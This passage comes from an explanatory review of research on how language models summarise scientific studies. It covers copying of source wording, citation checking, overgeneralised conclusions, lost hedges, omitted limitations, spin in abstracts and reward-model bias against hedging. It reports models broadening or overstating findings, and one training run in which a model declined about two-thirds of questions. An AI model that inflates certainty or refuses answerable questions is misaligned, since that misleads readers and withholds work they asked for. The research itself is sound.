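| Same, with a penalty for drifting from the original model | 92% | 39% | 60 | 15% | 42% |
| Same, with a penalty for copying | 92% | 12% | 37 | 65% | 20% |

The plain reward nearly doubled the copying and produced very short answers that were right less often. Penalising copying reduced it, but the model then declined to answer about two-thirds of the questions. Part of the problem is that the standard training method gives every sentence the score of the whole answer, so a copied sentence in a high-scoring answer is rewarded as much as an original one.

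Training on pairs of answers had a smaller effect. When Pham and colleagues trained the model to prefer the better-supported answer in each pair, copying rose to 53%. It still rose to 45% when both answers in each pair copied the source about equally.

They also tried rewarding only sentences that are supported, add information beyond the question and are not copied. Across four small models and five collections of questions, this cut the error rate of the models' own sentences by 38% at the median, and the models wrote 46% more supported sentences of their own. A faithfulness reward can therefore avoid encouraging copying if it accounts for where the words came from. Whole answers did not clearly improve, though. Two LLM judges rated them about equal to the untrained model's.

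The experiment is limited as an explanation of copied summaries because it concerned question answering and does not show that the makers of ChatGPT or Claude trained them with such a reward. The reward also cannot explain the 39% of words that Qwen3.5-9B copied before the experiment began.

Some researchers deliberately train models to copy. The method in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* first produces answers made largely of source text, either by selecting and reordering source sentences, by also adding short links between them, or by revising a draft until it copies enough. It then trains a model to prefer these answers to more freely worded ones. With 365 training examples, three small models beat the best alternative method by 12 to 25 percentage points on questions whose supplied text contradicts common knowledge. Copying alone can't be credited with the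 whole gain, because where the correct answer was known, the researchers added it to the best copied response and added wrong answers to some of the rejected ones. This trained the models to rely on the text over their own knowledge as well as to repeat it.

### Citations and the cost of checking

To check a citation, a reader has to find the supporting passage and decide whether it means the same as the summary. In *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024) measured how much harder this becomes as the wording moves away from the source. They defined five points between a search engine's excerpts and a freely written answer. The examples below apply these points to two of the invented trials.

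| Point on the spectrum | What it allows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Extractive | Passages from the sources and nothing else | The conclusions of trials A and C, one after the other |
| Quoted | Marked quotations with a few linking words | The drug "produced a significant reduction in pain" in trial A but "did not significantly reduce pain in older adults" in trial C. |
| Paraphrased | New words, but exactly the same information | Pain fell significantly more with the drug than with placebo in trial A. Among older adults in trial C, the drug made no significant difference to pain. |
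| Entailed | Leaving out and combining information, but adding none | Only one of the two trials found a significant benefit. |
| Abstractive | Additional claims without a citation | The trials disagree, perhaps because older people absorb the drug differently. |

Worledge and colleagues had GPT-4 answer 480 questions with quotations, then rewrite each answer in more abstractive versions. The questions included ordinary web searches, requests for medical advice and questions that needed facts from several sources. Thirty-one trained annotators rated the answers and timed themselves checking individual sentences. The researchers also tested a system that added citations to GPT-4's answers afterwards, and Google's Gemini as of August and September 2024.

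Merely paraphrasing the quotations made sentences take over 40% longer to check. GPT-4 answers with citations added afterwards took about three times as long to check as quoted ones. They also scored over 200% higher for usefulness than the bare extracts, but their citations fully supported only 43% of the sentences that needed one, compared with 15% for Gemini. Newer models have replaced all of these, and their citations may be much better, but the difficulty a person has in comparing a paraphrase with its source probably depends less on the model.

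This is good evidence that quotation helps the person who checks, but it doesn't show that asking for citations makes a model copy, because Worledge and colleagues told GPT-4 how closely to follow the sources. The evidence for that link is correlational. Pham and colleagues report that when a different team led by Liu studied AI search engines in 2023, more precise citations went with more copying and with answers that people found less useful.

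Later work has tried to make paraphrases easier to check. *Concise and Sufficient Sub-Sentence Citations for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) presents a method for citing only the part of a source sentence that matters, with enough context to identify its subject. If such citations make checking quick, readers have one less reason to want a summary that copies its sources.

### Grounding rules in prompts

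A grounding rule is an instruction to support every statement with the supplied sources. Suppose a user asks for a summary of the three painkiller trials, with a grounding rule and a page number after each claim. A sentence copied from trial A meets both requirements. "The benefit may fade with time" is a reasonable inference from trials A and C, but it doesn't appear on any page of either, so a cautious model might leave it out.

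Grounding rules may encourage models to reuse source wording, but the evidence is conjectural. Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* that their own grounding rules made quotation the safest way to comply, but they did not test a prompt without the rules, and one of their three tools used no direct quotations. Their explanation also concerns marked quotations, whereas much of the copying in summaries is unmarked. Researchers could test the effect directly with little effort by giving a model the same papers with and without the grounding rules and comparing the density of the summaries.

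### The case for and against copying

A program can find an exact quotation in its source with a simple text search. The reader then only has to check that the summary has not taken it out of context. With a paraphrase, the reader also has to check that it means the same as the source.

Copying exact wording can also preserve hedges that limit a claim, such as "may" and "in this sample". The sentence that Llama-2-7B reworded shows how easily rewording can drop a qualifying phrase. But copying keeps a hedge only if the copied text includes it. A summary could take "the drug did not significantly reduce pain" from trial C and leave out "in older adults", which would turn the result into a general finding even though every word matched the source.

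The main argument against copying is that a copied sentence is only as reliable as its source. "Patients taking the drug reported substantial improvement in their pain" would pass any check for faithfulness because the sentence appears in trial B's paper. The check would not account for the trial's open-label design or drop-outs, or assess whether the investigators were right to call the improvement "substantial".

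Copying also cannot supply a comparison that no source contains. One question in Worledge and colleagues' test was whether the directors of two films came from the same country. The quoted answer gave four accurate quotations about the films and their directors, and the paraphrased answer reworded the same facts, but both left the reader to work out the answer. Only the entailed answer included the conclusion that the countries differed, since one director was Argentine and the other British. Across questions of this kind, annotators found paraphrases no more useful than quotations but rated entailed answers much higher.

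The same applies to the painkiller trials. The investigators in trial A wrote about their own 240 patients and did not explain why people over 65 in trial C did worse, so whoever summarises the two trials has to write that explanation from scratch.

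## Which limitations and study details go missing

A summary can copy or reword its sources faithfully and still leave out details that readers need to judge a result. These details fall into five groups, and the table gives an example of each from the invented painkiller trials.

| What goes missing | Fuller version | Version with the omission |
|---|---|---|
| Sample and setting | Among 500 people over 65, the drug made no significant difference to pain. | The drug made no significant difference to pain. |
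| Design and comparison | Patients who knew they were taking the drug reported less pain than patients on usual care. | Patients taking the drug reported less pain. |
| Size and uncertainty of the effect | Pain was 1.2 points lower with the drug than with placebo (95% CI 0.4 to 2.0 lower). | Pain was significantly lower with the drug than with placebo. |
| Stated limitations | Pain fell more with the drug, but the investigators warn that losing 18 of 60 participants may have inflated the difference. | Pain fell more with the drug. |
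| Hedging words | The drug may relieve pain. | The drug relieves pain. |

The first four shortened sentences are accurate but misleading, because readers will assume, for example, that trial C's result applies to adults of any age. The setting can matter as much as the patients' age, since results from specialist pain clinics may not apply well to people who see a family doctor.

Dropping a hedge, unlike omitting other details, changes the claim itself. Researchers have therefore measured both whether details are missing and whether the remaining text goes beyond the study's own claims. The evidence is most detailed for the second fault, overgeneralisation.

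### Broader claims in summaries of single texts

*Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts to find out how often models broaden a finding. Each summary covered a single text. Of the summaries, 4,300 were of abstracts from a set of 200, half from four leading medical journals and half from general science and psychology journals, including *Nature* and *Science*. The other 600 were of 100 full reports of clinical studies.

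Two researchers looked in every text for three kinds of claim about results:

- A generic claim describes a whole category in the present tense without giving a quantity, as in "the drug relieves pain in adults".
- A present-tense claim turns what happened in a study into something that holds now. One model changed "did not result in" to "does not significantly increase" when summarising a trial of coffee and heartbeats.
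- An action-guiding claim recommends something, as in "doctors should consider the drug".

They called a text's conclusion generalised if it contained at least one of these and restricted otherwise. A third researcher coded 100 of the texts without knowing which came from models, and the results largely agreed with theirs (kappa between 0.79 and 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement).

One of their examples concerns dulaglutide, a diabetes drug. The original abstract concluded that two specific weekly doses controlled blood sugar better than placebo through 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without affecting their body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for improving blood sugar control in this group. Its summary specified the patient group but omitted the doses, the comparison with placebo, the duration and the lack of effect on body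 mass index.

The table shows how often each model's summaries of the 100 medical abstracts contained a generalised conclusion. Of the abstracts themselves, 20% contained one. Peters and Chin-Yee tried three prompts, though not on every model: a simple request for a summary, a request to work step by step, and a request to avoid inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple | Step by step | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
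| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 37% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 50% | 56% |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51% | | |
| Claude 2 | 19% | | |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 75% | 80% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | | |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 76% | 93% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 39% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | | |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 68% | 87% |

Subtracting the abstracts' 20% from these figures gives the study's best-known result, that DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26 to 73% of cases. This is a net difference, so summaries that narrowed a claim cancel out some of those that broadened one. Narrowing was rare, however. With the simple prompt, LLaMA 3.3 70B broadened 71 abstracts and narrowed two.

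The three Claude models stayed closest to their sources, and Peters and Chin-Yee found no significant difference between any of them and the original abstracts. The contrast with other models is less sharp than the significance results suggest, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet generalised in 40% of its summaries, twice the rate of the medical abstracts and almost the same as ChatGPT-4.5's 41%, which did differ significantly from the abstracts. Peters and Chin-Yee also concluded that newer models tended to do worse. ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B fit that pattern, but ChatGPT-4.5 did better than GPT-4 Turbo.

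How often summaries broadened a conclusion also depended on the source. Of the 100 abstracts from general science journals, 88 already had a generalised conclusion, so a model could add one in only 12 cases. GPT-4 Turbo's summaries raised the number from 88 to 91 for these abstracts, and from 20 to 50 for the medical abstracts.

### The effects of prompts and temperature

Most models generalised more often when the prompt told them not to introduce any inaccuracies. Across the models tested, this prompt nearly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion compared with the simple request (odds ratio 1.90, 95% CI 1.11 to 3.26). DeepSeek's rate on the medical abstracts rose from 46% to 87%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31% to 24%, so the effect varied by model. The step-by-step prompt made no significant difference overall, although it also raised DeepSeek's rate.

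Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token, and at zero the software always picks the most probable one. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7. They recommended a low setting for important work, but many chat interfaces do not let users change the temperature.

### Human summaries and the meaning of an odds ratio

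Peters and Chin-Yee compared summaries that GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek wrote of the 100 full articles with summaries of the same articles in *NEJM Journal Watch*, where experts summarise medical papers for doctors. The models' summaries had higher odds of containing a generalised conclusion than the human ones (odds ratio 4.85, 95% CI 3.06 to 7.70). The human summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in this respect.

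The paper's abstract describes this as "nearly five times more likely", which readers may take to mean that the rate was five times as high. An odds ratio compares odds, and the odds of something are the share of cases where it happens divided by the share where it does not:

Odds = p / (1 − p)

LLaMA 3.3 70B generalised in 89% of its summaries of medical abstracts, so its odds were 0.89 / 0.11, or about 8.1. The abstracts themselves generalised in 20% of cases, so their odds were 0.20 / 0.80, or 0.25. The odds ratio is therefore about 32, although 89% is only about four and a half times 20%. Peters and Chin-Yee report a higher odds ratio for this model, 39, from a regression that also accounts for the prompt, the temperature and differences between abstracts.

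An odds ratio of 4.85 means a less than fivefold difference in rates, and how much less depends on the human rate. If 20% of human summaries had generalised conclusions, the models' rate would be about 55%, or 2.7 times as high. If the human rate were 50%, the models' rate would be about 83%, or 1.7 times as high, which is still a large gap.

The comparison also favours the human writers, because specialists write *Journal Watch* for other doctors. Peters and Chin-Yee point out that press officers have more reason to exaggerate, so a model might do better than a press release and worse than *Journal Watch*.

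### Is broader wording a fault?

In the newsletter essay *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch argues that the study measured wording and did not test whether the evidence justified the broader claims. Abstracts are unusually cautious, while readers expect a summary to interpret a little. By this argument, part of what the study counts as error is a difference between two kinds of writing.

The painkiller summaries show that the coding can penalise a sound synthesis and pass a list that omits nearly all the study details. The good summary concludes, "The drug may bring modest relief over three months." That sentence would probably count as generalised because it is in the present tense and has no quantity in its subject, even though it rests on a careful weighing of three trials. Without its last sentence, the poor summary would count as restricted, because the three conclusions it copied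 are all in the past tense. Yet it would still omit every sample size, effect size and drop-out rate.

Peters and Chin-Yee did not claim to judge whether the broader statements were justified. They argue that someone who asks only for a summary has not asked for a wider conclusion. This argument is persuasive for a single abstract, but less so for a synthesis, where the user wants a conclusion that goes beyond each study.

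There is also evidence that wording affects how readers judge findings. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 432 people research conclusions in generic, past-tense or hedged form. Laypeople judged the generic versions more widely applicable and more credible than most scientists did. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, given the same task, rated them higher still. The experiment tested how people and models interpret existing sentences, so it does not show that newer models still write overgeneralised summaries.

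### Tests on newer models

No one seems to have repeated the 2025 study in full on 2026 models. Grawitch tried the study's three prompts on ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, using Peters and Chin-Yee's own article as the text, and found that the models did not reliably produce the same kinds of generalisation. Grawitch acknowledges that this was an informal check on one article.

The closest larger test concerns hedging. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models rewrite scientific and medical texts, then used GPT-5.4-mini to judge whether the original or the rewrite expressed more certainty. One radiology report gave chronic lung disease as a possible explanation for a feature on a chest X-ray, and Qwen3 8B's paraphrase presented it as the explanation. On 240 pairs that people also rated, GPT-5.4-mini matched the average human rating better than a typical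 individual rater did, though the raters agreed only weakly with one another.

Belem and colleagues had five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, paraphrase, simplify or summarise 500 academic abstracts. Of the claims the models kept, 15 to 25% changed in certainty, and increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. The researchers had not yet checked this whole-document measure against human ratings, so they treat the result as initial evidence.

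Larger models were not consistently better. When asked to rewrite a finding as a news report, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty in 56% of cases, compared with 75% for Haiku. GPT-5.4 changed it in 46%, about the same as the smallest model in its family, but mostly by making the finding sound less certain.

Belem and colleagues found the opposite effect of temperature from Peters and Chin-Yee. Setting it to zero increased distortion in every model, mainly by making claims more certain. The two results may both be right, because Belem and colleagues' models rewrote single sentences and certainty is different from breadth. But a temperature of zero is not a dependable safeguard. Belem and colleagues also did not find the harmful effect of the accuracy prompt. Their instruction against unsupported content reduced distortion slightly.

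### Numbers and study quality

Models omit some kinds of detail more than others. In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise the records of 200 clinical trials in 150 to 200 words each. An annotator scored 51 of the summaries from 1 (a clear fault) to 3 (fully faithful). They averaged 2.73 for conveying significance and confidence intervals correctly, 2.71 for balancing favourable and unfavourable findings, 2.29 for numerical accuracy, and 1.55 for avoiding claims that the record did not support.

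In this test, models more often added too much than distorted the statistics. The test conditions helped them, because each record listed outcomes and results in separate fields and the prompt told the models to acknowledge missing data. A model could also score well on statistics without including a confidence interval in every summary. The test used a single annotator, so it doesn't show how far another reader would have agreed.

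Models can also mention study quality more often than people do. In *Using Large Language Models to Summarize Evidence in Biomedical Articles*, Colder Carras, Qureshi and colleagues (2026) compared short annotations of 15 papers, written by two researchers and three versions of ChatGPT, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5. Two assessors checked whether each annotation discussed both the study's quality and its place in the literature. They found this in 73% and 80% of ChatGPT's annotations, but in only 27% and 10% of the researchers'.

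This is good evidence that models can include critical appraisal when the task calls for it, as an annotated bibliography does. It doesn't show that they do it well, because the assessors gave credit for a discussion of quality even if it was wrong. They found errors in 36% and 64% of ChatGPT's annotations, compared with 17% and 27% of the human ones. The assessors were not supposed to know who had written each annotation, but one of them guessed correctly almost every time.

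### Limitations in answers drawn from many papers

The tests so far gave a model one text at a time. Yifei, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *RESEARCHQA*, tested answers to research questions that usually need several papers. Their collection has 21,400 questions from 75 fields, which they produced from survey articles, the papers in which researchers review the work on a topic:

1. They gathered surveys from leading journals and conferences in each field.
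2. GPT-4.1-mini turned sections of the surveys into questions with reference answers.
3. The same model wrote a rubric for each question, a list of about eight things that a good answer should contain. It based some items on the survey and others on its own knowledge, then merged and ranked them.
4. A judge model scored each answer on every item, from 0 (not covered) to 4 (completely covered).

Annotators with doctoral-level expertise checked a sample and thought that 87% of the rubric items deserved at least a sentence in the answer.

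The best of 18 systems was Perplexity's sonar-deep-research, which searches for papers and writes a report on them. It completely covered about 48% of the items that asked for a limitation, 48% of those that asked for a comparison, and 11% of those that asked for a particular citation. It completely covered 56% of the items that fitted none of the named types, so limitations were only a little harder than ordinary content. An answer that didn't completely cover an item could still have covered part of it.

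The 48% may be too high, because in a comparison with experts, the judge model marked 26% of items as completely covered, while the experts marked only 12%. But some of the omissions came from the researchers' 250-word limit on answers. When they lifted the limit for 225 questions, the same system wrote 1,431 words on average, and its coverage across all types of item rose from 76% to 85%.

Limitation items in this test often concern the known weaknesses of a method rather than those of a particular study. Yifei and colleagues sorted the items by keyword, and their example of a limitation item is whether the answer addresses the weaknesses of CTC, a scan of the colon, in detecting small polyps. The equivalent for the painkiller trials would be an item on the drawbacks of self-reported pain scores, which an answer could cover without mentioning that trial B lost 30% of its participants. Limitation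 items were also rare, at 2.7% of the total.

### Age groups in summaries of several studies

The most direct evidence on multi-study summaries concerns one detail, the participants' ages. *LLMs Do Not See Age* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2025) introduced DemogSummary, a collection of 44 systematic reviews and the abstracts of about 1,200 studies that those reviews included. Each review dealt with children, adults or older adults. A model received the abstracts of all the studies in a review, typically 20 to 30, and wrote an abstract for the whole review.

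The researchers then compared the age terms in the model's text with those in the published review. Such a term might be "children", "adults aged 18–35" or "community-dwelling older adults". They counted a term as retained if the summary contained it or something close enough in meaning. The omission rate is the share of the review's terms that the summary lacks. Their overall measure, the Demographic Salience Score, also penalises terms that the review does not contain and summaries that run too long. With the weights they chose, it comes to this:

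Score = share retained − share unsupported − length penalty

Suppose the published review has four age terms and the summary includes three of them plus one that is not in the review. The share retained is 0.75, the share unsupported is 0.25, and the score is 0.5 if the summary is short enough.

The table shows the share of terms retained with an ordinary prompt and, after the arrow, with a prompt that named the age group.

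| Model | Children | Adults | Older adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 84% → 87% | 81% → 62% | 92% → 85% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 97% → 89% | 78% → 93% | 98% → 98% |
| Longformer | 91% → 91% | 45% → 45% | 95% → 95% |

With the ordinary prompt, all three models omitted the most terms in reviews of adults. Longformer, an older model for summarising scientific papers, omitted more than half. Stating the studies' age group in the prompt helped in some cases and hurt in others, even though it gave the model the main age term.

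A model could retain most of the terms and still write a poor summary. Qwen2.5 kept nearly all the terms for children, but 58% of the age terms it used were absent from the published review, and its texts were far too long. It scored zero for that group, compared with 0.72 for GPT-4.1 Nano. Qwen2.5's scores may be unreliable, however, because some of its published penalties with the second prompt are greater than 1, which is impossible for a share.

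These figures also depend on the fact that Aghaebe and colleagues scored each summary against the published review, not the abstracts the model had received. A term could therefore count as omitted even if no abstract contained it. One summary, for a review of ways to help young adults stop smoking, mentioned prisoners. The researchers counted this as unsupported because the review did not mention prisoners, though one of the abstracts may have.

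### The gap in the evidence on several studies

Of the three main tests, only DemogSummary gave models a fixed set of studies to combine. It showed that such summaries can omit details about who took part, and that the amount omitted varies with the model and the age group. Peters and Chin-Yee did not test such summaries, but their result makes overgeneralisation likely there too, since a conclusion about several trials has to cover several groups of patients at once. Yifei and colleagues found that even a system built for research often covers limitations incompletely when it draws on many papers. The models in all three tests date from 2025 or earlier.

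None of the three checked whether a summary of several papers gives each study's comparison group, blinding, confidence interval or drop-out rate. DemogSummary could not have shown this even for age, because a summary that mentions "older adults" once gets credit for the term no matter which trial it attaches it to. Working from abstracts also hides the loss of any detail that appears only in the full papers.

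Overall ratings are a poor substitute for such a count. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), specialists gave similar scores on standard scales to literature summaries by experts and by language models. They noted only in written comments that the models' summaries, which date from early 2025, often lacked clinical relevance and depth of interpretation.

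In a direct test, researchers would first list the five kinds of detail for each full paper. They would then ask for summaries of one, three and ten papers, allowing the same number of words per paper, and count the details attributed to the right study. If a larger share went missing as papers were added, lack of space could not be the reason. People would also have to summarize the same papers at the same length for comparison, because the annotations Colder Carras and colleagues collected show that human writers leave out study quality too.

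## Why findings survive and qualifications do not

Trial B lost 18 of its 60 participants, and a summary can omit that fact for several reasons. The investigators may not discuss it, or may discuss it in the paper but not in the abstract, which may be all that the model receives. A model with the full paper may use the space for something else, or may fail to identify it as important. The evidence is strongest on what abstracts omit and weakest on how training affects what the model includes.

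### What abstracts leave out

Many systems work from abstracts because publishers often charge for the full papers, and abstracts seldom mention limitations. In *All That Glitters Isn't Gold*, ter Riet, Chesley and colleagues (2013) examined 300 papers published in 2007 in 30 medical journals. Of these, 219 (73%) acknowledged at least one limitation, and typically three, in the discussion section. Only 16 (5%) mentioned one in the abstract. For the 81 papers that acknowledged no limitations, a model with the full text would have had to work them out from the methods.

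These papers are nearly 20 years old, and reporting may have improved since. Industry-supported studies also listed 0.65 fewer limitations on average than other studies, after adjustment for journal, design, size and quality. A model that relies on these lists could therefore make industry-supported studies look sounder than others.

Authors may also state their main result more confidently in the abstract than elsewhere in the paper. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) used the open-weight model GPT-OSS 120B to score about 14,000 articles from eight journals. The model rated how strongly the authors claimed their main result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusions, from 1 to 10. In the six journals outside the humanities and social sciences, the discussion had the lowest average score, and either the abstract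 or the conclusions had the highest. Supplying the full paper may therefore not help much if the summarizing model takes its wording from the conclusions. Thelwall used one model and articles from one publisher, and did not test summaries.

Collections of abstracts can also miss whole studies or count them twice. In a student-workshop paper, *Beyond Abstracts*, O'Doherty, Nolan and colleagues (2024) checked the Cochrane reviews that an earlier team had used to test GPT-3. After removing duplicates and unsuitable reviews, they had 45 reviews based on 394 studies. The earlier collection covered only 200 of those studies but held 239 abstracts, because researchers often publish several papers on one study and the collection included each paper separately. If one trial led to three papers, a model given all three abstracts might treat them as three trials that agree.

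O'Doherty and colleagues found abstracts for 320 of the studies and tested how useful they were. Claude 3 Haiku wrote a conclusion for each review, and GPT-4o judged whether it agreed with the review authors' own. When Claude had only the abstracts, 14 of the 45 conclusions agreed. This rose to 20 when Claude also had Cochrane's record of each study, which lists the patients, treatments, comparison, outcomes and risk of bias, and to 23 when it had the reviewers' statistical comparisons as well.

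Agreement rose slightly for all three Claude models tested when the abstracts were removed at that point, though the change was not statistically significant. The abstracts seem to have added little useful information to the other material. The differences in agreement are more meaningful than the levels, because GPT-4o judged agreement strictly. It found no agreement for the GPT-3 conclusions from the earlier test, although human raters had found nearly 50%.

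### Spin in abstracts

Spin is reporting that makes a treatment look better than the results justify, for example by drawing attention away from a main outcome that showed no significant benefit. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier survey that found spin in about 60% of the abstracts of trials with a non-significant main outcome.

One test of how models respond to spin used 30 abstracts from cancer trials that contained it. Another team had already rewritten each abstract without spin, keeping it within 25 words of the original length and replacing the treatment's name with a label. In one pair, the original concluded that treatment A was "at least as effective as comparator B", while the rewritten version concluded that it was "not more effective". Both versions gave the same main result, a hazard ratio of 0.92 (95% CI 0.74 to 1.14). The interval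 includes 1, which would mean that the disease progressed at the same rate on both treatments, so the trial did not show that either was better.

Yun and colleagues asked 22 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whether each abstract contained spin. They also asked the models to rate from 0 to 10 how likely the treatment was to benefit patients, a question cancer researchers and clinicians had answered in the earlier team's study. The models then wrote plain-language summaries, and three of them rated the benefit again from the summaries alone. A second set of 150 abstracts came from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research, and GPT-4o wrote their spin-free versions.

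| Measure | Cancer trials | Other fields |
|---|---|---|
| Models' average accuracy in detecting spin | 67% | 60% |
| Rise in benefit rating with spin, models | 3.4 points | 2.0 points |
| Rise in benefit rating with spin, human experts | 0.7 points | Not tested |
| Rise when models rated the plain-language summaries | 2.5 to 4.3 points | 0.8 to 1.7 points |

Spin in the cancer abstracts raised the experts' ratings, but it raised every model's rating by more. On average, the experts did rate the spun studies as less rigorous.

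Spin in the abstracts carried over into the summaries. Yun and colleagues could not tell whether the models had added to it, and no human readers rated the summaries.

Some of the effect may come from missing information as well as slanted wording. In the pair above, the rewritten abstract reports death rates and another outcome with no significant difference. The original omits both, so a model given only the original cannot include them in its summary.

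### What models keep when space is short

Lyu and Ke found that summaries draw mostly on the results sentences of an abstract, but this does not show which facts a model omits first. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a way to test this. The researchers asked 13 models to summarise the same text in 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words. The shorter the summary a fact still appears in, the higher its priority for the model.

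The texts included 200 abstracts of randomised trials and 106 discussion sections from astrophysics papers. For each kind of text, GPT-4o produced questions that summaries typically answer, such as what the main intervention was. Another model answered each question from the source text and split the answer into single claims. A program then checked how many of those claims the summary supported:

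Score = claims the summary supports / all claims in the answer

The answer to a question about trial B's design might contain four claims: the trial was randomised, it was open label, it compared the drug with usual care, and it lasted four weeks. A summary that mentions only the comparison with usual care would score 0.25.

Even the 10-word trial summaries included the topic of the study and the condition treated, but the design and the statistical significance of the results appeared mainly in summaries of 100 words or more. Frequency in the abstracts did not explain these priorities. Only 26% of the abstracts reported on adverse effects, for example, but summaries of those abstracts kept this information fairly consistently.

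The researchers also asked experts and the models themselves to rate how important each question was for a summary. The table shows some of their published examples, with all values on a scale from 1 to 5. The "in summaries" column shows how much of the answer the models included in 200-word summaries.

| Question | Field | In summaries | Models' own rating | Experts' rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
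| Implications or recommendations | Trials | 4.6 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Results compared between groups | Trials | 3.2 | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| Significant statistical results | Trials | 2.5 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Broader context | Astrophysics | 4.6 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| Limitations | Astrophysics | 1.1 | 3.6 | 2.3 |

The physicians wanted the numbers and thought readers could draw the implications themselves, but the models' summaries favored implications over numbers. Limitations scored close to the minimum, even though the source was a discussion section, where authors usually put them. The astrophysicists did not rate limitations highly either, and one thought they were best left for readers who study the whole paper.

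Each model ranked the questions in almost the same order across repeated runs, so rerunning a summary may recover a missing detail by chance but is unlikely to change what the model generally omits. The comparison with experts is less reliable because only three physicians took part and the astrophysicists agreed only weakly with one another. The models date from 2024 or earlier.

Adding papers could make the shortage of space worse. A 300-word summary of three trials has about 100 words for each, which is roughly the length at which design and significance began to appear in this test. With ten trials, it has 30 words for each. The researchers summarised one text at a time, so this is an extrapolation, but it suggests that a summary with a fixed word limit would omit methods before findings.

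The position of a fact in the input may matter too. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* cites two 2024 studies, by Ravaut and colleagues and by Laban and colleagues, which found that models' summaries favour content near the beginning or end of the input. A research paper usually has its abstract at the beginning, its methods in the middle and its conclusions at the end. If a user pastes in trials A, B and C, all of trial B is in the middle. This could explain why a summary omits trial B's drop-outs, but it is still conjecture that position affects whether limitations are omitted, and newer models may behave differently. Researchers could test it by giving a model the same papers in several orders and checking whether the omissions depend on the paper or on its position.

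### Training on examples and preferences

Before LLMs, researchers trained summarising programs on human-written summaries, and the obvious summary of a research paper is its abstract. If only 5% of abstracts state a limitation, a program trained on them will learn to leave limitations out. Scoring its output against abstracts reinforces this, because the program gets no credit for mentioning a limitation that the abstract omits.

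LLMs may have learned the same habit from the many abstracts in their training data. Nobody seems to have tested this by training one model on summaries with limitations and another on summaries without. Imitation of similar examples is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the salience researchers deliberately chose texts that people rarely summarise, such as discussion sections on their own, and the models still gave limitations very little space.

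Preference training is another possible cause. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that human raters may score answers that sound confident and apply widely above those that are hedged or very precise. Models would then learn to write broad statements because these seem helpful to the most people. Peters and Chin-Yee cite earlier work in which preference training made models express unwarranted confidence, but they did not test the idea on summaries.

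In support of this explanation, they note that ChatGPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released only as a research preview, overgeneralised less than most of the other new models. They reason that a model still in development may have had less preference training. This is weak evidence, since it rests on one model and a preview can already have had extensive preference training. The Claude models also count against a simple version of the explanation, because they stayed closest to their sources even though Anthropic trains them on human feedback too. If preference training is responsible, the effect must depend on what the raters are asked to reward.

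Part of the proposed mechanism does have experimental support. Developers often collect people's choices between pairs of answers and train a reward model to predict them. The reward model's scores then guide the training of the assistant. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on questions with known answers. They compared plain answers with the same answers introduced by "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". A good reward model should score them in this order:

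correct and plain ≥ correct and hedged ≥ wrong and hedged ≥ wrong and plain

All five tended to score unhedged wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. When the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy in choosing it over a wrong answer fell by 22.6% on average.

A penalty for length could also discourage qualifications, because they add words. On school mathematics questions, several of the newer reward models chose the correct answer less often when it was about 480 words long instead of 170. An older reward model favoured long answers.

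Fein and colleagues reduced the bias against hedging by removing the pattern associated with it from the reward models' internal calculations. The adjusted models scored plain answers higher on questions they had originally judged correctly, and hedged answers higher on those they had got wrong. The bias is therefore an avoidable result of learning from human preferences.

These experiments show how reward models score hedged answers, but not that assistants trained with those models drop limitations from summaries. "I'm not entirely sure" expresses the writer's doubt, whereas "30% of participants dropped out" is a definite statement about a trial, so a reward model that penalises the first might give the second a high score for being specific. Hedges such as "may" are closer to what Fein and colleagues tested, so their result explains the loss of hedging words better than the loss of sample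 sizes or drop-out rates.

### Recognising a limitation and volunteering it

A model can recognise a limitation more easily when a paper states it explicitly. If trial B's investigators write that 18 withdrawals may have biased the result, the model only has to repeat the warning. But it has to infer the risk of bias itself if they report only that 60 people started and 42 finished.

*Can LLMs Identify Critical Limitations within Scientific Research?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested the harder task on AI papers. Human experts chose suitable flaws for each of 500 papers, and GPT-4o edited the text to introduce them, for instance by removing a comparison with an established method or replacing a dataset with an unsuitable one. The resulting 1,000 test cases each had one planted flaw. The prompt named the broad area to examine, such as experimental design, and a system passed if one of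 its top three criticisms identified the right type of flaw.

In a second round, the systems also received extracts from related papers.

| Reviewer | Planted flaws found | With related papers |
|---|---|---|
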